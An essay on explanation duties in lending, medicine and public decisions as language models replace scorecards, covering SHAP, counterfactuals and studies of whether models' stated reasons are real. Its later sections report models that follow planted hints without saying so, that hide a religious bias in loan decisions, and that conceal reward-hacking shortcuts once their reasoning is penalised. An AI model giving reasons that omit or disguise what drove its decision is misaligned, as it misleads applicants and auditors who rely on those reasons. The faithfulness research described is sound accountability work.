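# Explanation rules in finance, healthcare, hiring and government as language models replace interpretable models

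## What explanation rules asked for, and how simple models met them

An explanation duty is a legal or supervisory requirement that an institution say how or why it reached a decision. Lenders, hospitals, employers and public bodies all have such duties. In the United States, two federal statutes entitle people to a notice of the reasons when a lender denies them credit, as Ammermann explains in *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* (2013). The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people certain information about automated decisions. For a long time institutions could meet these duties fairly easily, because many of their decisions relied on point scores, checklists and short sets of rules. Many institutions now use large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and generate text in reply.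 Nobody can read the reason for an answer directly from such a network, and the effect on the duty to explain varies by field.

The older tools were mostly interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to trace how each input changed the result. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that one definition of interpretability can fit every field. For data in neat columns, such as a credit file, she treats the number of terms in a model as a useful measure, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Rudin traces point scores, a type of interpretable model, back to 1928, when the criminologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners on their chances of breaking parole, and physicians have since drawn up hundreds.

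### A scorecard, worked through

A hypothetical lender scores applicants on four factors and lends to anyone with at least 500 points. Credit utilisation is the share of available credit a person is already using, and enquiries are recent applications for credit elsewhere.

| Factor | Maximum | Applicant's points | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Credit utilisation | 180 | 90 | 90 |
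| Age of accounts | 140 | 70 | 70 |
| Recent enquiries | 130 | 120 | 10 |
| Total | 650 | 470 | 180 |

The applicant has 470 points, so the lender refuses her. To find the reasons, a clerk subtracts the points she received from the maximum on each line and sorts the differences. She lost 90 points on utilisation and 70 on the age of her accounts, so the letter gives those two reasons. *Credit score reason codes*, from the consumer site Credit.com, describes the same subtraction for real credit scores, which usually come with up to four reasons. FICO, the company behind the best-known American score, publishes standard wordings for these reasons, which it drafted with the concerns of federal bank regulators in mind.

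The method measures the distance from a perfect score, but the lender's decision depended on the distance from the cut-off. People with excellent credit therefore get negative reasons too. According to myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*, these reasons generally mark where they fell just short of the maximum. In the worked case, full marks on both payment history and enquiries would add 20 points and leave the applicant at 490, still below the cut-off.

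She is 30 points short. If she had scored 120 points for utilisation instead of 90, she would have reached 500 and the decision would have been reversed. A counterfactual explanation is a statement like this one, of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Thirty more points for the age of her accounts would also have reversed it, but she can only wait for her accounts to get older, whereas she can improve her utilisation this month by paying down a card.

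All of this works because the lines add up and the explanation is the calculation itself. The explanation is therefore faithful, meaning that it names the factors that produced the result. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) make the general point that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

### Who needs the explanation, and for what

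Explanations go to people with different tasks. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) sorts these people by their role in relation to a system, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives a longer list, from engineers to auditors. Four kinds of recipient matter most for decisions about loans, treatment, jobs and benefits.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) sets out three aims for explanations given to the person affected: helping them understand the decision, giving them grounds to contest it, and showing them what to change for next time. The refused applicant can check the utilisation figure against her card statements and dispute it if it is wrong. Otherwise, she knows which debt to pay down.

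A loan officer, doctor or caseworker who uses the tool has to decide whether to act on its output and may have to justify the action later, as *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) notes. Often they must add information the model never had. An officer who learns that the applicant ran up her card balance on a hospital bill, and has since repaid it, can see which line of the scorecard is out of date and roughly how much correcting it would change the score. Rudin's contrasting example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges must factor that in themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know they have to.

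Supervisors and banks' internal model validators care more about the model as a whole than about any one applicant. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that supervisors generally expect firms to explain the models they use for critical activities, so that supervisors can judge whether the outputs are appropriate and hold the firm to account. The paper cites guidance from the international body of insurance supervisors that auditors and supervisors need fuller technical information than policyholders do. With a scorecard, a validator can recompute any score by hand and test each line's points against the repayment record.

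A court has to decide whether the decision was lawful and who is accountable for it. A readable model saves work here too. Anyone who reads Burgess's list can see that it gave prisoners points towards a prediction of failure for being a "recent immigrant". But even with a scorecard, it takes statistics to tell whether a permitted factor is a proxy for a forbidden one, and Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions can.

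One sheet of paper with four lines on it goes a long way towards serving all of these people.

### Explaining opaque models after the fact

A model is opaque if nobody can follow how it gets from input to output by reading it. Rudin separates two causes, complexity and secrecy. A neural network is opaque because it is too complex. She argues that COMPAS is probably opaque only because its owner keeps it secret, since its documentation suggests a formula that people could read. This difference matters because a court order or a contract can require an owner to disclose a formula, but disclosure doesn't make a complex model readable. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype one in a hundred, roughly seven forms in ten contain a mistake. Secrecy also prevents defendants from checking whether such a mistake affected their score.

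Institutions that want the accuracy of an opaque model but still have to give reasons turn to after-the-fact explanation, which a separate method or the model itself supplies once the output exists. Feature-attribution methods divide a single prediction among the inputs. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, starts from the model's average prediction, adds the applicant's details one at a time, and records how far each moves the output. Because the order affects these changes, SHAP averages them over all possible orders. The resulting shares add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average.

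SHAP also works on the scorecard, where it shows that the main reason for a low score can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. If the four factors are independent, each factor's share is the applicant's points for it minus the average applicant's points. Suppose the averages are 180, 100, 120 and 110. Her shares are then +10, −10, −50 and +10, and the age of her accounts replaces utilisation as the main reason for her low score. Both answers are valid, because the clerk compared her with a perfect applicant and SHAP compares her with an average one. Anyone with the scorecard can see both comparisons, but someone who receives only a list of reasons from an opaque model cannot.

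Wachter and colleagues proposed to leave the model closed and give people counterfactuals. Their standard case is an applicant who earns £30,000, is refused a loan, and learns that with £45,000 she would have got it. Finding such a statement is a search problem. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the applicant's real data and *y′* for the result she wants. The method looks for altered data *x′* that make the following sum as small as possible:

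λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term penalises distance from the wanted result, and the second penalises distance from the real applicant's data. The search raises λ until the result is close enough to the wanted one. The choice of distance *d* determines what kind of changes the applicant is advised to make. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each variable by how much that variable usually varies, then add up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only one or two variables.

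They tried this on a small neural network that predicts first-year grades at law school. The network has 941 weights, far too many to convey to a student, but each counterfactual fits in one sentence. For the two Black students in their example, the smallest change that would give them an average predicted grade altered their race as well as their entrance-exam score, which showed that the model depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part.

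Rudin rejects this approach for high-stakes decisions, mainly because a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the model. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. So any separate explanation is wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person who receives it can't tell whether it is wrong in her case. Worse, an explanation can match the model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model made them. For example, if a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, a stand-in could make nearly the same predictions from race, because the three are correlated. The stand-in would then wrongly give race as the reason a Black person was rated a risk.

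Her objection to counterfactuals is that the useful one is the change that is easiest for the applicant, and the lender does not know whether that is saving $5,000 or getting a better-paid job. Wachter and colleagues partly foresaw this and suggested offering several counterfactuals. That helps, but the applicant still sees only a sample of the model's behaviour, whereas the scorecard would show all of it.

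Rudin says that replacing an opaque model with an interpretable one usually reduces performance little or not at all on structured data. In 2018 FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, a relative of the scorecard, and won a prize. She reports that interpretable and opaque models performed equally well on those data. Three rules about age and past offences also did as well as COMPAS on records from a Florida county. She thinks such simple models exist because a great many models are often almost equally accurate on the same data, and a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. She and her co-authors restated this argument in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024). She proposes forbidding opaque models wherever an interpretable one performs equally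 well. As a weaker alternative, she would require sellers to report how well an interpretable one performs.

Others favor after-the-fact methods because they work with any model and so require no sacrifice of accuracy. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes this appeal but also lists many negative results, including a finding that such explanations fail to serve their purpose in many legal settings. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turned each explanation into a predictor by adding up the effects it assigns to each feature, then tested it on unseen data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the opaque models averaged 0.917, an additive model 0.900, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP 0.895. They think this leans against Rudin's position, since an institution could keep the extra accuracy and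 lose little of what the interpretable model would have shown. They add that it does not settle the debate, which also depends on auditing and on people's ability to contest decisions.

The same numbers can be read in Rudin's favour. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the accuracy that the additive model misses to interactions, cases where the effect of one factor depends on another, which no additive explanation can convey. If they are right, the accuracy an institution gains by switching to an opaque model comes largely from interactions that the explanation leaves out.

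Simple models also lose more accuracy in some cases than in others. In a test on 21,574 donated kidneys, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) found that readable rules lost essentially no accuracy where two interpretable models both certified the decision, and that most of the extra errors arose where only one did. *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts a wider accuracy gap for data with very many dimensions. Some regulators have become more relaxed about limited explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think financial authorities may have to accept less of it in return for better performance, provided that firms assess the risks and add safeguards.

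Rudin's accuracy claim is strongest for the data that scorecards already use, which has a limited number of meaningful columns. Much of the appeal of a language model is that it can work with data that isn't arranged in columns.

### Where the scorecard's method fails

A scorecard has a fixed list of questions with a maximum score for each. An LLM can take a letter, a medical note or a whole case file, so there are no maximum scores to subtract from, and any phrase in the text might have affected the result. People can't understand the model by reading its weights either, because even small LLMs have billions of them, and Wachter and colleagues already found 941 hard to convey. Many developers also keep the weights secret, which makes their models opaque for both of Rudin's reasons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to trace the computation inside large models, but *Data Governance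 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates that work as immature and not yet usable for showing compliance.

The wording of an application can also affect a language model's decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives the example of two loan applications with the same income, credit score, debts and purpose, one written in flawless English and the other full of errors. The model mentions the low credit score in both responses but reaches opposite decisions.

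Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, measured how often rewording a complaint changes an automated decision about it. He took complaints about financial firms from a US government database, had LLMs rewrite each one in 36 styles with instructions to keep every fact, and asked automated systems to choose a remedy. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8% of the time from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% of the time from GPT-5-mini. The 36 versions did not all get the same answer for 14.6% and 22.9% of complaints, respectively. Two other models, acting as auditors, flagged material changes of fact in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites they checked, but excluding those rewrites hardly lowered the disagreement.

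All of these systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to changes in relevant facts as to the largest difference between groups of writing styles, so they were not deciding at random. Both OpenAI models are small and well behind the most capable current models, so the rates may not carry over to newer ones.

The same text does not always get the same answer either. When Priest gave GPT-4o-mini identical complaints again on a later day, the remedy matched in 97.2% of cases. Wording varied more. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that about 24% of repeated runs of that model produced distinct text, even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Priest's figure suggests that different wording usually does not mean a different decision. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that small differences in computation have little effect when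 a model gives its next word a probability near 0 or 1, but a considerable effect when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. If the same holds for a yes or no on a loan, the unstable cases are the borderline ones, where applicants have the most reason to ask what decided the outcome.

Both kinds of variation weaken counterfactual explanations. "Had you written more formally, you would have got the loan" may be true, but a lender could not defend it as a reason. If a second run on the same text can reverse the answer, a reversal after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it until someone has run both versions many times. Wachter and colleagues saw a similar problem in image recognition, where changes too small to see can flip a result, and they cautioned that counterfactuals were not yet reliable explanations for such data, which seems true of free text as well.

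### Four jobs for a language model

How much of this matters depends on what the LLM does, and institutions use LLMs in four ways that are easy to confuse.

When an LLM reads a case and makes the decision itself, everything an explanation would have to cover happens inside the model. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) tested prompts that told an LLM to act as a financial expert, described an applicant in words and asked for a "Y" or an "N" on whether the person would repay.

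In **scoring**, the model returns a grade or a probability, and a person or a rule sets the cut-off. Only the cut-off is open to inspection. Graded output can look steadier than it is. Priest also tested Jev, a system that returns a probability for each remedy instead of text. Jev's scores varied less between versions of a complaint than its top choice did. But when a threshold turned the scores into payments at the same overall rate as GPT-4o-mini's, two versions got different decisions 3.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% for GPT-4o-mini. That difference is within the margin of error.

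An organization can use an LLM here and still keep something like a scorecard. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), the LLM proposes ten yes-or-no features in plain words, and logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, classifies the cases. On home-equity credit data, one of the ten features is whether revolving debt exceeds 40% of the limit, which a lender can check against a credit report. An LLM that judged the cases directly did no better than chance on this data. According to the paper, using such reasons in legal notices would first require audits for fairness and for proxies of protected traits. Where the input is free text, something must also judge whether each feature is present, and that step may be opaque.

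When a model summarises a file and an official makes the decision, little has formally changed, because the official can still give reasons. But she knows only what the summary kept from the file. She can sincerely explain her decision without knowing that the model left out a page that would have changed it. Comparing the summary with the file would help more here than reading a log of the model's reasoning.

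An LLM can write the explanation for a decision made by something else, such as a credit model or a caseworker. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) distinguishes an LLM that translates SHAP values into prose from one that has to work out which factors mattered. A reader can check the translation line by line against the SHAP values, but any errors in those values carry over into the prose. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) applies the idea to medicine, using an LLM that draws on retrieved documents to explain a clinical tool's output.

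When the same LLM makes a decision and explains it, the two tasks can interfere with each other. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) warns that telling an LLM to speak as an underwriter, or to write to the applicant, can change the decision as well as the explanation. An LLM will always give reasons when asked, but only experiments can show whether those reasons produced the decision.

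*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes a related complaint about using LLMs to explain human decisions. Predicting a decision and writing a plausible rationale for it are both easier than identifying what produced it. For example, a letter that blamed the 470-point applicant's refusal on her recent enquiries would be plausible, and true but incomplete, since she did lose 10 points for them. She could wait for the enquiries to drop off her file, apply again with 480 points, and still be refused.

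## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real reasons

The reasons in the clerk's letter were the real ones because they came from the same arithmetic as the refusal. An LLM writes its reasons word by word, as it writes everything else, and nothing in that process ensures that they match what decided the case. Checking whether they match usually takes an experiment.

### Changing one thing at a time

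A tester runs the model on a loan file and keeps the decision. She then changes one thing in the file and runs the model again. If the decision flips, the change probably caused it. She reads the reasons that came with the new decision and checks whether they mention the change. The share of flips that pass this check is the faithfulness rate:

faithfulness rate = flipped decisions whose stated reasons mention the change ÷ all flipped decisions

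Suppose a lender takes 200 applications that its model approved and adds a sentence to each saying that the applicant recently moved from abroad. The model now refuses 20 of them. Its stated reasons mention the move in 5 of those 20, so the faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 15 applicants would get letters citing their debts or income. Those letters might describe the file accurately, but the model had approved the same applicants with the same debts and income before the sentence was added.

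The rate depends heavily on which answers are counted. If the model also mentions the move in its answers on 75 of the 180 applications it still approves, it mentions the move in 80 of 200 answers, or 40%. That looks better, but 75 of those 80 mentions come from cases where the move made no difference.

The test also only covers changes that somebody thought to try. A model could pass for recent migration and fail for spelling.

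### Hints in exam questions

Most researchers have run this test on multiple-choice exams, where they can easily insert a hint and see whether the answer follows it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how the work developed. Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted misleading cues in prompts, such as worked examples in which the position of the answer followed a pattern. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models did not mention the cues in their chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers.

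In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation included the hint 25% of the time, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a detailed explanation doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons are the real ones.

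Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The kind of hint mattered more than the number of parameters a model used, which explained almost none of the variation. Models acknowledged the stolen key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%.

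These rates depend heavily on how researchers count. Three of the experiments included DeepSeek-R1, and they produced four quite different figures for it.

| Experiment | Cases counted | How a mention was detected | DeepSeek-R1's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Answers the hint changed | An LLM judge | 39% |
| Young | Answers the hint changed | An LLM judge, asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint | 74.8% |
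| Young | Answers the hint changed | Keywords, then three LLM judges for unclear cases | 94.8% |
| Mehta (discussed below) | All questions with a hint | Keywords | 32.3% |

Young attributes the gap between his main figure and Chen's to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. His two methods disagree most on hints that cite a professor. The method that starts with keywords found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of those cases, while the judge found one in 53.9%. Presumably many of the explanations name the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. The judge's stricter standard is the right one for a refused loan applicant, because she can't learn from a passing mention of her postcode that it was the reason for the refusal.

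Which text people read also matters. Reasoning models produce a long working text and then a shorter answer, and an institution would normally send only something like the answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) found that someone who read only the answers would miss more than half of the cases in which a hint had an effect, and that in 11.8% of cases neither text mentioned it. Young thinks the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. That seems too strong, since the prompt asked for an answer to an exam question, not for an account of what had influenced it. Either way, a lender that keeps the working text has better evidence of what influenced a decision than the letter it sent provides.

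Asking models for the missing information can make them disclose more, but it may also produce false reports. Mehta (2026) tested this on 11 models in December 2025 for *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Adding a note that researchers were monitoring the reasoning made no significant difference. Telling the models to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but with the same instruction, they also appeared to report a hint 68.2% of the time when the question contained none. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models follow wrong hints more often.

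The 68.2% may be too high. Mehta's detector searched for words such as "hint", so it could have counted a reply saying there was no hint. But even a much lower figure would be a problem for a lender, because an applicant who receives a list of everything that might have mattered can't tell which items actually mattered.

### Loans and diagnoses

*Biases in the Blind Spot* tests seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, which are closer to real decisions than artificial exam hints are. An LLM reads a small sample of the files and guesses which factors might affect decisions. For each factor, the method makes two versions of each file, one with more of the factor and one with less, and counts how often the decisions differ. It flags the factor if the differences lean significantly in one direction and the tested model cites the factor in no more than 30% of those cases.

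One of the flagged factors was a single sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In the paper's example, the model discussed the same debt-to-income ratio in both decisions, treating it as an insurmountable problem when it refused the application and as outweighed by good credit when it approved it.

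The reported p-value implies that about 350 decisions flipped, roughly 220 in favour of the minority-religion version and 130 against it, so many of the flips can't have come from a consistent preference for minority religions. Some may be chance, since the experiment ran each version only once. The result is good evidence about how the model treats religion across thousands of files, but weak evidence about why it refused any particular person. The models also cited some of the factors tested. In 83% of the results across all three tasks where the method did not flag a factor for a model, the model had cited that factor.

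AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, compared stated reasons with SHAP values. They gave three small LLMs real loan records from LendingClub, an American lending platform, and asked for the probability that each borrower would repay. Separately, they asked each model whether a given feature helps or hurts. On the two features they examined closely, the answers mostly matched the SHAP values. But Gemma-2-9B answered that a high debt-to-income ratio counts against a borrower, although, judging by its SHAP values, high ratios raised its prediction of repayment.

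The same group found worse agreement in a larger test. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) used four small models to predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. The models could describe each feature's effect as positive, negative or neutral, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Average agreement with SHAP ranged from 25% to 50% across the models, and from 29% to 57% when the prompt also asked for a rationale. Words like "cash" and "profit" sound positive however a model uses the numbers, and the paper suggests that the models relied on the features' names.

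This is a slightly unfair test of an explanation, because the prompt was about each feature in general and didn't include an applicant. It measured whether a model could predict its own behaviour, not whether its reasons for a particular refusal were faithful. The models also performed poorly. On the LendingClub data, the best LLM scored 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, while LightGBM, a conventional model built from many decision trees, scored 0.73. A bank with tabular data would have little reason to use these LLMs.

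A study of medical questions reached a similar conclusion. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then blanked out the parts of each question that matched steps in the model's stated reasoning, one at a time, and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. The paper takes this as a sign that the stated reasoning often did not determine the answer, but the remaining evidence may have been enough to support the same answer. If a patient has several signs of meningitis, deleting one should not change the diagnosis, even for a doctor who relied on all of them.

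Another of their experiments is harder to dismiss. They added a line saying that a particular wrong answer was correct, and the models chose that answer in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the line in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes the study as workshop-scale and says it used only multiple-choice questions, so these percentages can't be taken as rates for real clinical notes.

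*Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives an example closer to ordinary practice. It changed the facts in a medical question and measured how much each one affected the answer. The patient's living conditions and medical history affected a Claude model's answer most, but its explanations often left out both. They always mentioned the physical examination, which hardly affected the answer. This is only one question, and every model tested did badly on it, but it shows that an unfaithful medical explanation may list plausible findings that a doctor would have no reason to question.

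A hospital that validates a tool only on accuracy learns little about whether its explanations are faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which used 150 medical exam questions, found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. This may again be partly because a well-supported diagnosis stays the same when any one finding is removed.

### Incomplete reasons and false ones

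Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse incomplete explanations with false ones, since an explanation that omits a hint may be merely incomplete. A network's computation is spread over a huge number of operations, so a few sentences about it must leave most of it out.

To support this, they took explanations that had failed the hint test and put them through other tests. One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had some effect on it. In many settings more than 20% of these explanations passed, and in one setting 60% did. Another test trained the model to forget one reasoning step and checked whether the answer changed. For one of the three small models, at least half of the explanations passed.

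They also sampled 128 responses to each question, and asked how likely it was that at least one of *k* explanations would mention the hint. If *n* responses follow the hint and *c* of them mention it, that probability is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 20 responses of which 4 mention the hint, the probability is 20% for one explanation, 62% for four and 90% for eight. In their experiments with the professor hint, one model reached almost 90% with 16 explanations, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, drawing more explanations hardly helped.

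Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a factor doesn't prove the rest of an explanation false. But this measure doesn't help an applicant much, because it has to rise with *k* whenever some explanations of a case mention the hint and others don't, and she gets only one letter rather than sixteen. If the letter leaves out the factor that changed the result, it can mislead her as badly as a false one. For example, she could spend a year paying down debts when the model had rejected her because of her spelling.

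Models seem more likely to disclose an influence on their answer when they have to work it out. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) hid hints inside puzzles, such as long multiplications, that a model had to solve before it could use them. The models tended to write out this reasoning even when they could have solved the puzzle silently. By analogy, an LLM that has to add up an applicant's monthly commitments may well show the sum. Reacting to a foreign name or a clumsy sentence takes no such work, so it may go unstated, even though applicants would often most want to challenge influences like these.

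### The same decision with different reasons

Priest's complaints showed that a rerun or a rewording can change an LLM's decision. Zaman and Srivastava's repeated samples show that the stated reasons vary too. The reasons can vary even when the decision stays the same. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* found that consistent answers, and agreement between answers, can hide different reasoning.

Institutions should therefore keep the text from the original run, together with the exact prompt and model version. If an applicant sues after a year and the lender asks the model to explain the refusal again, the new text explains a new run. Taking a majority vote over ten runs would make the decision more consistent, but it would leave the lender with up to ten sets of reasons and no obvious way to choose among them.

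Random variation also affects the faithfulness tests, though not always enough to matter. Suppose the models in Young's experiment changed their answers by chance about 3% of the time, as GPT-4o-mini did when Priest gave it identical complaints again. The question has three other options, so about 1% of runs would land on the hinted answer by accident. The hints changed 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model, so chance explains little of their effect. An effect of 3.7 percentage points is harder to distinguish from chance, and detecting it takes thousands of files.

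### Training models to give better reasons

Developers can also try to train models to report their reasons more accurately. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports that training on counterfactuals improves models' accounts of which inputs they used. The danger is that training changes a model's account without changing its behaviour.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or getting a good grade without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned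 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop in mentions.

The training run was small and not part of any model that Google released, and its task had nothing to do with loans. But a lender could make the same mistake. If its model's stated reasons sometimes mention religion and the lender trains the model until they stop, the model may still respond to religion without mentioning it. Its explanations would then look better to an auditor but reveal less about its decisions. It is safer to treat a bad explanation as a reason to test the decisions.

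Rewarding a model only for good outcomes doesn't reliably make it state its real reasons. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that models rewarded during training for exploiting hints learned to do so, but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

### Measuring the effect of each passage

An institution can measure how each part of the prompt affects the output instead of relying on the model's stated reasons. SHAP can do this for an LLM by hiding parts of the input and rerunning the model. It needs only the outputs, so it works on a commercial model whose weights are secret if the model returns a probability or the tester samples enough answers to estimate one.

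The main drawback is the number of runs. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues used four random orderings of the features and five background examples, so explaining one loan with 21 features took about 440 model calls. By the same formula, a letter divided into 500 phrases would need about 10,000. A lender could reduce this number by grouping phrases into paragraphs, but the explanation would be less precise.

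Attribution could reveal that a sentence about religion raised an applicant's chances, even if the model never mentioned it, but it couldn't show why. If the word "hospital" lowers a score, the model may have associated it with illness, unpaid bills or something else, and the attribution number would be the same in each case. Hiding words can also make a text so odd that the model responds to the gap itself. As with the scorecard, the result also depends on the baseline, which could be the same letter without the sentence about religion or one that names another religion.

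### Looking inside the network

Another approach is to trace the model's computation. Zaman and Srivastava looked for traces of a hint in explanations that never mention it. They used the logit lens, which converts the numbers partway through a network into the words they would produce if the computation stopped there.

A trace shows only that the information was present at that point. They used causal mediation analysis to find out whether it affected the answer. This method separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the written reasoning from the part that does not. They found that a hint can act partly through reasoning that never mentions it. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to select facts that favour his answer. This supports their view that the written reasoning contributes to the answer, but someone who has to rely on it would still read a sound-looking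 argument without knowing why the model made that argument rather than the opposite one.

This kind of tracing needs access to the weights, which most lenders and hospitals that rent a commercial model don't have. The main experiments used models with three to eight billion parameters and short questions with a known hint. Finding an unknown influence in a forty-page case file is much harder, and someone would still have to translate the result into a reason an applicant can use.

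### Letting the LLM read and a simple model decide

The remaining option is to have an interpretable model, such as a scorecard, make the decision. The LLM only reads the documents and fills in the form that the model uses. Young describes an early version by Lyu and colleagues, in which an LLM translates a question into computer code and an ordinary program runs the code to get the answer. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues mention work by Buckmann and Hill (2024) that combines LLMs with logistic regression.

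An LLM could read the bank statements and card agreements of the applicant with 470 points, calculate that she is using half of her available credit, and enter that on the form with a reference to the source page. The scorecard then gives her 90 of 180 points for utilisation, and her letter can cite utilisation as faithfully as the clerk's did. If the LLM misread a statement, she can point to the page to show the error.

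The design guarantees faithfulness only after the form has been filled in. While filling it in, the LLM might still overlook a document or be influenced by irrelevant details. This is fairly easy to check when the entry is a figure from a statement, but much harder when it is a judgement such as "gives a credible explanation for missed payments", where the answer could depend on how well the applicant's letter is written. The scorecard would then include the effect of writing style as if it were a fact about the applicant. A lender can test for this with the same method as before, by rewriting the letter without changing its facts and checking whether the form changes.

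This remedy is also less flexible. Young notes that Lyu's method does not extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into code. Similarly, a form has no line for circumstances its designers did not foresee, and handling such circumstances is one of the better reasons to use an LLM. An institution could send those cases to a person. This still looks like the best remedy for decisions that rest mostly on checkable facts, because it gives the applicant a reason she can verify without trusting the LLM's description of itself.

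### People misreport their reasons too

Defenders of LLMs can reply that people don't meet this standard either. The classic source is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the one on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using general theories about what would be a sensible cause, much as AlMarri and colleagues think LLMs judge a feature by its name.

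Psychologists disputed how far this goes. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) argued that many such experiments ask participants for something they could not know, because the effect shows up only when researchers compare groups. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued that people report fairly accurately what they are attending to while they work on a task, and less accurately why they did something when asked later. On that view, a caseworker's same-day notes deserve more trust than her recollection in court.

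The comparison with people is also fairer for some uses of LLMs than for others. If an LLM takes over a judgement that a caseworker used to make alone, both may misreport their reasons. But people's tendency to misreport their reasons is irrelevant when an LLM replaces a scorecard, because the old explanation never depended on anyone's insight into their own mind.

Scale also matters. Different loan officers have different quirks, some of which cancel out, and an applicant refused by one can try another. If several lenders use the same LLM, she faces the same unstated preference at each of them.

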